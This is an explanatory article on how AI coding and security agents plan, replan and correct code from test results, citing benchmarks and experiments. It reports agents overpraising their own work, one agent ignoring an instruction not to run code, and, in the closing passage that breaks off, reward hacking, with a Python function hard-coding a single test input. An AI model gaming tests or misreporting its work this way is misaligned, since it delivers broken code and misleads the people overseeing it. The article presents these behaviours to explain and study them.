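# How AI agents plan and adapt in software development and cybersecurity

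## How an agent works through a task

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A language model alone only produces text. If a programmer describes a crash to it, it replies with a likely cause and perhaps some suggested code. An agent built on the same model can open the program's files, run the program, see the crash, change a line and run it again. Software developers use agents to write and repair code. Security teams use them to investigate signs of an attack, to look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and to advise on what to do next. In all of these jobs, the agent repeats the same short loop of calling a tool and reading the result.

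### The loop

The model can only output text, so it relies on the ordinary software around it, called the harness, to act on files and networks. When the model outputs a request such as "run this command in this folder", the harness carries it out and returns the result. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a tool as something that takes a name and an input and returns a string of text. Command lines, web searches and databases of security logs all fit that description. If the sandbox (the walled-off environment where the agent runs its code) fails halfway through a command, the harness passes the model an error message in the same way, and the model can choose to try again.

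Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, described the full cycle of the company's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). In his example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model, which returns some brief reasoning and a call to the shell tool to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the reasoning, the call and the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message to the user with no further tool call. The harness then hands control back to the user.

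Codex sends the full history with every request, so whatever the model has learned about the task so far is in that growing text, called its context. The model cannot use a test result that is missing from the context. The context window limits how much text the model can take into account at once, including its own output. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, which can be enough to reach this limit. The harness then replaces the history with something shorter, which affects long tasks in particular.

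Resending everything also costs more than one might expect. If each step adds $k$ tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), then $n$ steps send

$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With a thousand tokens a step, a hundred steps come to about five million, although the final prompt holds only a hundred thousand. Providers soften this by storing the computation for the part of a prompt that has not changed since the last request, which brings the computing cost back to roughly linear growth. The saving requires the old prompt to be an exact beginning of the new one. So when something changes in the middle of a task, the agent's permissions for instance, Codex adds a new message where it can and leaves the earlier one as it was.

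### Thoughts, actions and observations

A run is one attempt at a task, and researchers usually write it as a sequence of steps with three parts each. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), a paper on malicious AI models, gives the usual definitions. The thought is a passage of reasoning about where things stand and what to do next, the action is a call to a tool, and the observation is whatever the tool returns. In symbols, let $c_1$ be the instructions and the task. At step $t$ the model writes a thought $h_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t, h_t)$, where $\pi$, the policy, stands for the model's behaviour. The tool returns an observation $o_t$, and the next context is

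$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, h_t, a_t, o_t).$$

When an agent reasons incorrectly, the error enters its context in the same way as a correct observation, which is one reason a single early mistake can spoil a long run.

The interleaving goes back to *ReAct* (short for "reasoning and acting"), a 2022 paper by Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton and Google. Until then, most researchers had studied the two separately, using models that either reasoned to an answer without looking anything up or issued commands without explaining them. *ReAct* enlarged the set of possible actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought then counts as an action that changes nothing in the outside world and only adds to the context.

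ReAct's early results were more mixed than its later fame suggests. The paper tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, by giving it a few worked examples written by people and letting it search Wikipedia. On questions that required combining several passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, against 25.7% for acting alone and 29.4% for reasoning alone. On a fact-checking test, it scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. The big gains came in simulated environments, where ReAct beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points in a text game about household chores and by 10 in a shopping task.

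Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failed question-answering runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned, and for none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for the gains. In its experiments on sequential tasks, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task at hand, and even swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. These results are a good reason to doubt that interleaving made the 2022 models better planners. They are a weaker objection to the loop itself, which a coding agent needs anyway because the model has no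 access to a file's contents until a tool opens it.

### A small bug fix

Suppose a shop's software imports price lists from its suppliers, and a user reports that the import crashes. The run below is fictional but ordinary.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the report, find the code, reproduce the crash, fix it, run the tests. | Open the bug report | The import stops at the price "1,250.00" |
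| 2 | Some function must turn this text into a number. | Search the code for "price" | A function in `prices.py` changes every comma to a point, then converts the text |
| 3 | That would produce "1.250.00", which is not a number. Check. | Run the function on "1,250.00" | The same crash |
| 4 | The comma only separates thousands, so drop it. | Edit the line to delete commas | File saved |
| 5 | See whether anything else depended on the old line. | Run the tests | 41 pass, 1 fails: a German price, "3,50", should give 3.5 and gives 350 |
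| 6 | Some suppliers write decimals with a comma. The last mark in the price should be the decimal one. | Edit again: keep the last mark as the decimal point, delete the others | File saved |
| 7 | Check the tests and the original complaint. | Run the tests, then the function on "1,250.00" | All 42 pass; the price comes out as 1250 |

The plan is the single-sentence thought in step 1, which is enough for a job this size. For longer jobs, Codex gives the model a separate tool for writing and updating a plan. Steps 2 to 5 carry out the plan, but their details depend on what the agent finds. Before step 2, for example, it could not know which line to edit. The main adaptation comes at step 6, when the failed test shows that the assumption behind the first edit was false, and the agent drops both the assumption and the edit. A worse agent might have put the old line back or changed the test.

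After step 7 the model ends the run by writing a message to the user and calling no more tools. The model itself decided to stop there, judging that passing tests and a working example were enough. That judgement was a little hasty. If a supplier writes "1,250" with no decimals, the code will still read the price as 1.25, as it did before the fix, because no test covers that case.

A fixed script could use the same tools as an agent. It could search the code, replace a line, run the tests and email someone the result, but it would follow those steps in that order whatever it found. Scripts can branch ("if a test fails, restore the old file"), but a programmer has to foresee each branch. Someone who wrote a script to delete commas would not have had German prices in mind, which use a comma as the decimal point. A script is more predictable, though, because its owner can read everything it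 might do before running it, which nobody can do with an agent.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off as a scale of autonomy with five levels. Level 0 is a single fixed response to a single request, and level 1 follows explicit instructions one step at a time. At level 2 the system uses tools, following preset logic. At level 3, roughly where the bug-fixing agent belongs, it plans, acts and reflects with little oversight. At level 4 it also learns continuously. The survey rates the security risk as higher at each level, because the behaviour gets harder to predict and audit. Its example from security is monitoring, where a conventional system compares incoming data with fixed rules and thresholds, while an agent that finds something odd on one machine can fetch more logs, or look at the users and other machines connected with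 it.

### Where agents work

Coding is the easiest setting for agents because they can usually restore the files they change, and they can run tests to find out within minutes whether a change has broken something.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from alerts, which are notices from security tools that some activity looks suspicious. Many alerts come from the SIEM (security information and event management) system, the searchable database where the SOC collects its logs. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 86% of respondents named alerts from software on laptops and servers as a trigger for their daily work, and 78% named SIEM alerts (Infosecurity Magazine, *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*, 2026). There are far too many alerts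 for people to read. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert.

An agent in a SOC takes an alert, searches the SIEM for related events, looks up the user and the machine, and either dismisses the alert or passes it to an analyst. It follows the same loop as in the bug fix but has no equivalent of the 42 tests, so if it wrongly dismisses an alert, its next observation will not reveal the mistake.

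Other agents look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) by reading code or by attacking a system with its owner's permission. They get good feedback, because an attack either gets in or fails. Their actions can be dangerous, so developers and testers often run them in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence.

In decision support, the agent investigates and recommends, and a person decides. An agent may be limited to this role only because it lacks one tool. For example, an agent with no tool for blocking a network address can only suggest that somebody block it. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes security teams that give agents tasks ranging from looking up information and ranking alerts to blocking addresses outright. Many of these teams are reluctant to hand over decisions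 that directly affect operations, and one respondent said that a confidently wrong agent is worse than a slow one.

### How widely people use them

Programmers now commonly use agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, found that 90% use agents at work at least weekly and 68% use them daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, though it weighted the results to correct for respondents who already knew its products. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found much lower daily use in April, at 40% of developers. A month or more of growth probably does not explain the 28-point gap, so the samples and the questions must differ too. But daily use is clearly rising, since it went from 14% of all Stack Overflow's respondents in 2025 to 37%.

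Developers can use an agent every day and still delegate only part of their work to it. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), drawn from the same survey, developers estimated that agents had written an average of about 47% of their previous month's code from start to finish. Only about 22% of developers put the share above 80%. These self-reported figures are rough. Respondents picked ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints, so the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

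People are also giving agents bigger jobs. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an analysis of Codex usage for OpenAI, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside software development. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that the team estimated would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This figure counts requests and doesn't measure how often agents succeed at tasks of that length.

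Security teams are further behind, though estimates vary with what each survey asked. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents used some form of AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. Most analysts used it on their own, without consistent checks on the output. In the Dropzone survey, 39% had AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations, but Dropzone has a commercial interest in the results. The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint asked specifically about agents, and its figures are probably the most accurate. Palmer reported them in October: 25% of security teams actively used agents, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering them for the next one to two years, and 20% had no plans to try them.

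## Making a plan and revising it

The plan in the bug fix was one sentence long, and the agent revised it as soon as a test failed. Bigger jobs need more planning in advance. An agent that moves a company's customer records to a new database has to copy the data before it deletes the old tables, and it should work out that order before it starts, because a mistake could lose the records. The four main ways to plan such a job differ in how much the agent works out before it acts.

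| Method | What goes in | What comes out | When the plan changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | The task and everything done so far | The next action | At any step | One model call per step, each with the full history |
| Full plan first | The task and the list of tools | Every action, in order | When a step fails, or never | One call, plus one for each new plan |
| Subgoals | The task, then each subgoal in turn | A short list of subgoals, then a plan for each | Usually inside one subgoal, sometimes the list itself | One call for the list and at least one per subgoal |
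| Lookahead | The current state, the possible actions, and a way to predict and score results | The next action, chosen by comparing whole sequences | After every action | Many predictions and scores for each action |

### One step or the whole plan

ReAct agents plan step by step, so each choice can use the latest result. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, asked whether agents need to do this for every tool call. A full-plan agent draws the whole sequence of actions $(a_1, \dots, a_T)$ from $\pi(q)$, where $q$ is the request, before it has seen any results. If step $k$ fails, it draws a new sequence from $\pi(q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_k, o_k)$. It then has the same information a step-by-step agent would have at that point, so the two methods differ only in how often the agent uses that information.

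The team gave full-plan and step-by-step agents the same tools and worked examples, and asked them questions that required several look-ups in a database of facts or in Wikipedia. Across five sets of questions and four models from 2025, neither method was clearly more accurate. The full-plan agents generally used a third to half as many tokens, mostly because a step-by-step agent resends the tool descriptions and history with every call. Some individual gaps in accuracy were large, in both directions. Gemini 3 Flash got 84.5% on one of the database sets with a full plan and 69.1% step by step, but Qwen3 got 51.7% on the Wikipedia questions with a full plan and 61.5% step by step.

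Repeated calls probably explain much of Gemini's trouble. On that database set, its step-by-step agent repeated a call with the same inputs in 29.3% of questions, compared with 1.9% for the full-plan agent. In one of the Wikipedia runs, the step-by-step agent searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, got an error, and sent the identical search again. On the same question, the full-plan agent rewrote the rest of its plan after each error, turned to the other director in the question, and then returned to Schlesinger with a more specific search. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write a complete plan leads the model to rethink its approach.

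These were well-defined questions with stable tools, and the team accepts that step-by-step planning may still be better when an agent has to explore first. Most bug fixes, including the price import fix, require that kind of exploration.

### When to replan

The full-plan agents in that experiment replanned when a call returned no valid result. This trigger takes little compute, but it misses any mistake that produces plausible output, such as the misread "1,250" in the price import.

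An agent can also replan at fixed intervals, after each milestone, when a second model advises it to, or when something unexpected happens. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compared these four triggers for agents that share a task with a partner. The agent that replanned on surprises kept an estimate of what its partner was doing and made a new plan only when the partner's behaviour contradicted that estimate. It usually made a handful of new plans per attempt. Agents using the other triggers earned similar rewards but typically made tens of new plans, and sometimes more than a hundred.

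The idea should also apply to software development, although nobody in that study was writing software. An agent could note beside each step what it expects to see, such as "all 42 tests pass", and replan if it sees anything else. The expectation has to be specific, because very little would contradict a vague one such as "the import works".

A new plan also has to differ from the old one. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) distinguishes an agent that retries the same call after an error from one that identifies the type of error and switches strategy. By that standard, Gemini's step-by-step agent could have adapted after every call but often didn't.

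### Subgoals and written plans

Splitting a job into subgoals is a compromise between the first two methods. For the customer database, the agent might decide to back up the records, create the new tables, copy the data, compare the two copies, switch the website over and delete the old tables. It fixes that order at the start, but works out how to copy the data only when it reaches that step and has seen the old tables. If the copying goes wrong, it can replan that step without changing the rest of the plan.

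More planning is not always worth the extra model calls. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) argues that simple tasks need only a rough plan and complex ones need a fully detailed one, and it describes training models to choose how much detail each task needs. Detail doesn't help if the list of subgoals is wrong, because an agent can carry out every item correctly and still delete the old tables too early.

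The plan is often a task list that the agent works through and edits. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the four-item list in the instructions of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and validate the fix. The harness doesn't enforce the list, so the model can skip or reorder items.

A written specification describes the finished result and leaves the steps open. For the price import, it would state that "1,250.00" and "1.250,00" both mean 1250. Its author would also have to decide what "1,250" means, which the agent in the bug fix never did. Writing a specification takes more thought than writing a task list, but the agent can then abandon its whole approach and keep the same goal.

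The third form is a dependency graph, which records, for each step, the other steps whose results it needs. Otani and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. Answering it takes four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent, and compare. The agent can look up Google and Instagram at the same time, but it must look up Instagram before it can find the parent. The depth $d$, the number of calls in the longest dependent chain, is 3 here. The breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth, or $4/3$. In the experiment, accuracy generally fell as depth or breadth grew, whichever way the agent planned.

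### Looking ahead

An agent can go wrong with any of these plans if it judges each step by how useful it looks on its own. Suppose ten tests fail because different parts of a program store dates in different formats, and the agent has two edits left. It could add a special case to the reports, the invoices or the calendar. It could also write a shared date function, which would fix only one test at first because no other code uses it yet.

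| First edit | Tests fixed | Best second edit | Tests fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special case in the reports | 4 | Special case in the invoices | 3 | 7 |
| Special case in the invoices | 3 | Special case in the reports | 4 | 7 |
| Special case in the calendar | 2 | Special case in the reports | 4 | 6 |
| Shared date function | 1 | Switch the whole program over to it | 9 | 10 |

An agent that picks the best-looking edit each time starts with the reports and ends with 7 tests fixed. An agent that looks two edits ahead scores each first edit $a$ by its own value plus that of the best edit $b$ that could follow it:

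$$V(a) = r(a) + \max_b r(b \mid a).$$

The shared function then wins, with $1 + 9 = 10$.

Considering more options at each step does not solve the problem. Beam search, a common technique, keeps a fixed number of the best-looking partial plans and extends each one. With a limit of three, it would keep the three special cases and drop the shared function before reaching the edit that brings the benefit.

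Lookahead fails too if the payoff is too far away. Say the agent has three edits left, and the 9 tests pass only after the third. Looking two edits ahead, it would see 7 tests for two special cases and at most 5 for any plan that starts with the shared function. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove a general version of this. If the largest possible reward for one step is $R$, there are tasks of $H$ steps on which an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead falls short of the best total by at least

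$$R \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor.$$

With 31 steps and a lookahead of two, the agent can miss ten of the largest rewards. This is a worst case built for the proof, so it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this.

Their experiments do give some indication. The agents answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a graph, as one might go from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. For each question, the team supplied part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer. The agent could see every available move and where it led, so missing information could not explain a failure. The models were from 2024, and the largest was GPT-4o.

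The team compared four methods. The single-step agent took the move with the best immediate score. Beam search kept eight partial routes, ranked by the scores of their individual moves. Simple lookahead simulated two moves. FLARE, the team's own method, ran 16 simulations of up to three moves before each decision. A language model compared whole routes, and FLARE used the results to update its estimate of each first move. It then made one move and started again. The team also identified traps, which are first moves that have a high immediate score but lead away from the answer or to a much longer route.

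| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

The accuracy column averages results for three sets of questions. Simple lookahead added about 6 points to the single-step agent's score, and FLARE added nearly 12. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 85.6% with FLARE, while GPT-4o got 78.3% working one step at a time. FLARE used an average of about 21,000 tokens per question.

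The first move mattered most. The differences between the methods disappeared when the team forced every agent to start with a correct move, and all the agents failed when forced into a trap. Even FLARE recovered from fewer than a third of its first errors, so most of its advantage probably comes from avoiding them. Its remaining failures came mainly from looping or stopping too early.

### From known environments to code and networks

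Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover environments with chance events or hidden information, and that a reliable score may be unavailable while the agent is planning. They ran one test outside the graph, in a text game about household chores, with GPT-4o mini. ReAct completed 61.3% of the tasks on its own and 77.8% with FLARE. However, a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which successful attempts earn a reward, completed 77.4% with no explicit search. The gap between 77.4% and 77.8% is less than one task out of 200. Training may therefore give a model much of what lookahead provides, which weakens the paper's claim that good long-range behaviour requires an explicit planning mechanism.

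Lookahead works fairly well for code because the agent can often try things out and has less need to predict. In the date example, it could make two copies of the program, try the special case in one and the shared function in the other, and run the tests on both. This takes time, and the comparison is only as good as the tests, but the scores come from running the code rather than from predictions.

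On a live network, the agent has no copy to experiment on, and it may not know which machines exist or what software they run. Trying an action also changes the situation, since a failed login can lock an account or alert the defenders. The agent therefore has to predict what would happen, and each prediction depends on the ones before it. When the agent is responding to an attack, it also has to predict how the attacker will react. I expect lookahead to help most where tests are fast and copies are easy to make, and least on a network the agent is seeing for the first time. Committing to one action and then replanning, as FLARE does, is still useful there because it limits how long the agent relies on a bad prediction.

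### What happens as tasks get longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for studying how agents fail on longer tasks. It covers websites, the command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. A task's length is the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so a purchase that requires eight actions counts as a short task even if an agent takes 50.

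They started from short tasks and lengthened them in two ways. One was to insert steps that the agent could not skip, such as extra permission checks on the command line. The other was to join $k$ separate tasks into one, which gives a length of

$$H^* = \sum_{i=1}^{k} H_i^* + \varepsilon,$$

where $H_i^*$ is the length of task $i$ and $\varepsilon$ counts any extra actions needed to coordinate them. For websites and the command line, the team began only with tasks that GPT-5 mini had always solved. Any later failures were therefore likely to come from the added length.

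Success fell abruptly in all four domains. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer. If a long task were a string of independent short ones, each with a 92.6% chance of success, it would take about 34 of them to lower the rate to 7.4%. The actual tasks involved three cubes and four basic actions, so combining the parts evidently added difficulty.

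The team collected 3,132 runs from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed, and used a language model to label the causes of failure. On a sample of 40 failures, its labels agreed well with a human expert's. Planning errors, which include bad subplans, steps in the wrong order and badly chosen actions, were the most common cause in every domain. They accounted for 94.9% of failures with the robot arms, 79.3% with databases, 74.9% on websites and 36.7% on the command line. In one database run, the task was to find enrolment, test scores and several other facts about a county's high schools, but the agent wrote a single query that counted the schools with high poverty. In a robot run, the agent went to pick up a second cube while still holding the first.

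The robot figure comes from agents that had to write their entire plan in advance and could not revise it, which left little room for any other kind of failure. The command-line agents could react to results, and their failures were much more varied, with 25.9% due to misread or unclear instructions and 17.3% to problems with the environment.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgetting become the main causes of failure as tasks get longer. Their evidence for the planning errors is strong, but their evidence for the shift is weaker, because the detailed results break failures down by domain and model but not by task length. Forgetting, in the sense of ignoring an instruction that is still in the context, is also rare: together with false assumptions, it makes up about 2.5% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. Information that had dropped out of the context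 altogether accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5 mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's.

### Do newer models need a plan from outside?

If agents fail mostly at planning, one remedy is to give them a plan. Liu and colleagues tested this on 21,120 SWE-agent runs, most of them on real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. They gave four models the standard four-item plan, no plan, or one of six variations with items removed, added, reordered or repeated.

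All four models fixed fewer bugs without the list. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral Small, because they worked in roughly that order anyway. It was larger for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which tended to go straight from reading the code to editing it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral Small are also the newer two models. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but Anthropic's experiment with separate planner and evaluator agents, which the next section describes, is consistent with one.

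A poor list could do more harm than no list. GPT-5 mini did nearly as well without a plan as with the full one, but did much worse when the team removed only the validation item, apparently because it followed the shortened list and submitted bad fixes. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the list told it to run the existing tests first, possibly because the long output distracted it from the bug. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because, with the reproduction item removed, it sent badly formatted tool calls in 349 runs, many of which ended early as a result.

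Even the standard list sometimes made results worse. After the team filtered out differences due to chance, each model had between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed without a plan but not with the list. In these cases, the list told the model to write a test that reproduced the bug, but the model wrote a wrong test and then kept changing the code to pass it. GPT-5 mini often avoided this problem by writing reproduction tests only for harder bugs. But repeating the standard list every five steps helped all four models, so they may have lost track of a useful plan as their runs grew longer.

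These results are compatible with HORIZON's, because a model can plan badly on long tasks and still gain little from a general-purpose list, which contains nothing about the particular task. When Liu and colleagues tried 31 harder bugs, the agents followed their plans less closely, and the two DeepSeek models often alternated between reading and editing without ever validating a fix. A developer who moves to a new model should therefore try it without the old plan before assuming it still needs one.

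## Correcting code from test results

Coding agents mostly correct themselves by running the code and using the result to choose the next change. This works only if the tests are right and the agent interprets their results correctly. It also lets the agent cheat, because code can pass a test without doing what the test's author wanted.

### The repair loop

An agent normally starts by reproducing the fault. For the price import, the agent ran the function on "1,250.00", which gave it a check that should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. It then hypothesized that the comma only separates thousands and edited the code to match.

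Next, the agent ran the tests and had to interpret a failure. A test can fail because the hypothesis is wrong, the edit contains a mistake, the test itself is wrong, or something unrelated, such as a missing library, stopped the program from starting. The agent can correct a mistake in the edit and keep its hypothesis, and it should leave the code alone if only a library is missing. But the German price "3,50" disproved the hypothesis, so the agent needed a new one.

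*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,745 published runs on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub. The agents ran tests an average of about nine times per bug, from 2 to 19 depending on the model and harness. Trying to reproduce the fault often didn't help locate it. In a separate experiment on bugs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had fixed, only 80 of the 164 times it ran code before its first edit gave any clue to where the bug was. The other attempts hit set-up errors or printed nothing useful.

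Most harnesses limit the number of repairs, and a low limit seems reasonable. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing tools with three inexpensive models, allowing up to ten repairs. Most of the improvement came from the first three or four repairs, and almost none came after the seventh. In one tool, the first repair raised the number of completed tasks almost tenfold if the model had not seen the tests at the start, but by only 4.6% if it had. Some of what looks like skill at repair therefore comes from using the tests to show the model what the code has to do.

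### New evidence and rereading

A failing test gives the agent new information. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls such a test an "executable counterexample". Compiler errors and crashes provide the same kind of evidence. A model that rereads its own code may notice a mistake, but it has only the knowledge and assumptions it used to write the code.

Two well-known methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, relied heavily on the model's own comments. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes Self-Refine as having a model criticise and revise its output, and Reflexion as having an agent store written feedback on one attempt to guide the next. The papers introducing them both reported gains over a single attempt. But a second attempt helps even if the model learns nothing from the first, because its output varies between attempts.

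Verma (2026) separated these effects in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. Small Qwen models tried 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with each kind of retry, by model size in billions of parameters.

| What the model received before retrying | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original request only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
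| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models did best when they never saw their failed program. Test output seemed to add 12.2 points for the smallest model compared with no retry, but asking again without it added more. Verma attributes this to anchoring. When the models saw their failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. The penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as the models' first attempts got better, so these results are weak evidence about the much stronger models now used as agents. But they support starting again from the original request when an agent keeps making small changes to the same bad idea.

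Revision can also ruin code that already works. Let $q$ be the chance that the current program is correct, $\alpha$ the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more revision changes the chance of having a correct program by

$$(1-q)\alpha - q\beta,$$

which is negative when $q > \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If a revision repairs 30% of wrong programs and breaks 10% of correct ones, it does harm on average once the program is more than 75% likely to be correct.

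In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) forced a small model to revise its code three times, whether or not the code needed it. With up-to-date test output, 82.0% of its programs were correct after one revision and only 67.3% after two. Outdated test results did even more damage. When a larger model received a failure report from an earlier version, it broke 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 of 135 when the report described the current code. An agent that can choose when to stop should do less harm than one forced to continue. Even so, a harness can easily save the last version that passed and record which version each test result belongs to. When Gao and colleagues tried stricter safeguards of this kind, the model broke no correct programs but repaired fewer wrong ones.

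With stronger agents, running the code made little difference. Lin and colleagues gave Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) 200 SWE-bench bugs and, in some runs, told them not to execute the project's code. With that instruction, their average fix rate was 1.25 percentage points lower, and Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction, but when the team blocked the commands on 100 of the bugs, it still fixed 63, compared with 67 when it could run anything. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from running code, and the models may have seen some of the fixes in training.

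The agents' own choice of tests probably explains part of this result. Among the bugs that the agents failed to fix with or without execution, Claude Code passed at least one of its own checks after editing in 81% of cases, and Codex did so in all of them. If an agent misunderstands a bug report, it can write a wrong fix and then a test with the same mistake, so the fix passes. A different judge might catch the mistake.

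### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*, had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. In 2026, Anthropic therefore gave planning, building and judging to three separate agents in a new harness for building whole applications.

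The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The specification described what the application should do and left out most technical detail, because a technical mistake at that stage would have affected everything built on it. The generator then wrote the application one feature at a time, in blocks of work called sprints.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what counted as done. Because they agreed before the generator wrote any code, it could not lower the standard later to fit what it had made. The agreement for the sprint that built a level editor had 27 criteria.

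After the sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running application in a browser and checked the data it stored. It graded the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults.

Rajasekaran gave the harness and a single agent the same request for a program that lets users make retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The running times and costs below come from Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*.

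| | Single agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Editing tools | Present, but in a rigid and confusing workflow | Richer, though the workflow was still unclear |
| Playing the game | Characters appeared but did not respond to input | Playable, with rough physics and a wall too high to jump |

The single agent's program looked fine until Rajasekaran tried to play a game and found a fault that an evaluator clicking through the application would probably have caught. But the three-agent run also lasted 18 times as long, cost 22 times as much and worked from a plan with 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, or what the single agent could have done with another $191.

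At first, the evaluator would find a real fault, wrongly conclude that it was minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults in less obvious places. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grades were reasonable. Even then, some bugs got through. Rajasekaran nevertheless found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. The later section on how mistakes spread covers models trained specifically as verifiers.

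Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. A drastic cut made the results worse without showing which part had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work, and because the new model was stronger, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the work at the end of the build. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator started coding straight away and built a smaller application.

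The simplified harness then built a music production program in about four hours, for $124. The generator worked for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found serious gaps: users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without recording anything. On easier work, Rajasekaran found that the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense with the stronger model.

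This is a developer's account of a few runs of the company's own models, not a controlled trial. Its best evidence is the list of specific faults the evaluator found, because those faults were real regardless of what a single agent might have achieved.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

An evaluator helps against honest mistakes. Agents also sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task, which researchers call test gaming or reward hacking. The function below "fixes" the price import in four lines:

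```python
def parse_price(text):
    if text == "1,250.00":
        return 1250.0
    return float(text.replace(",", "."))
```

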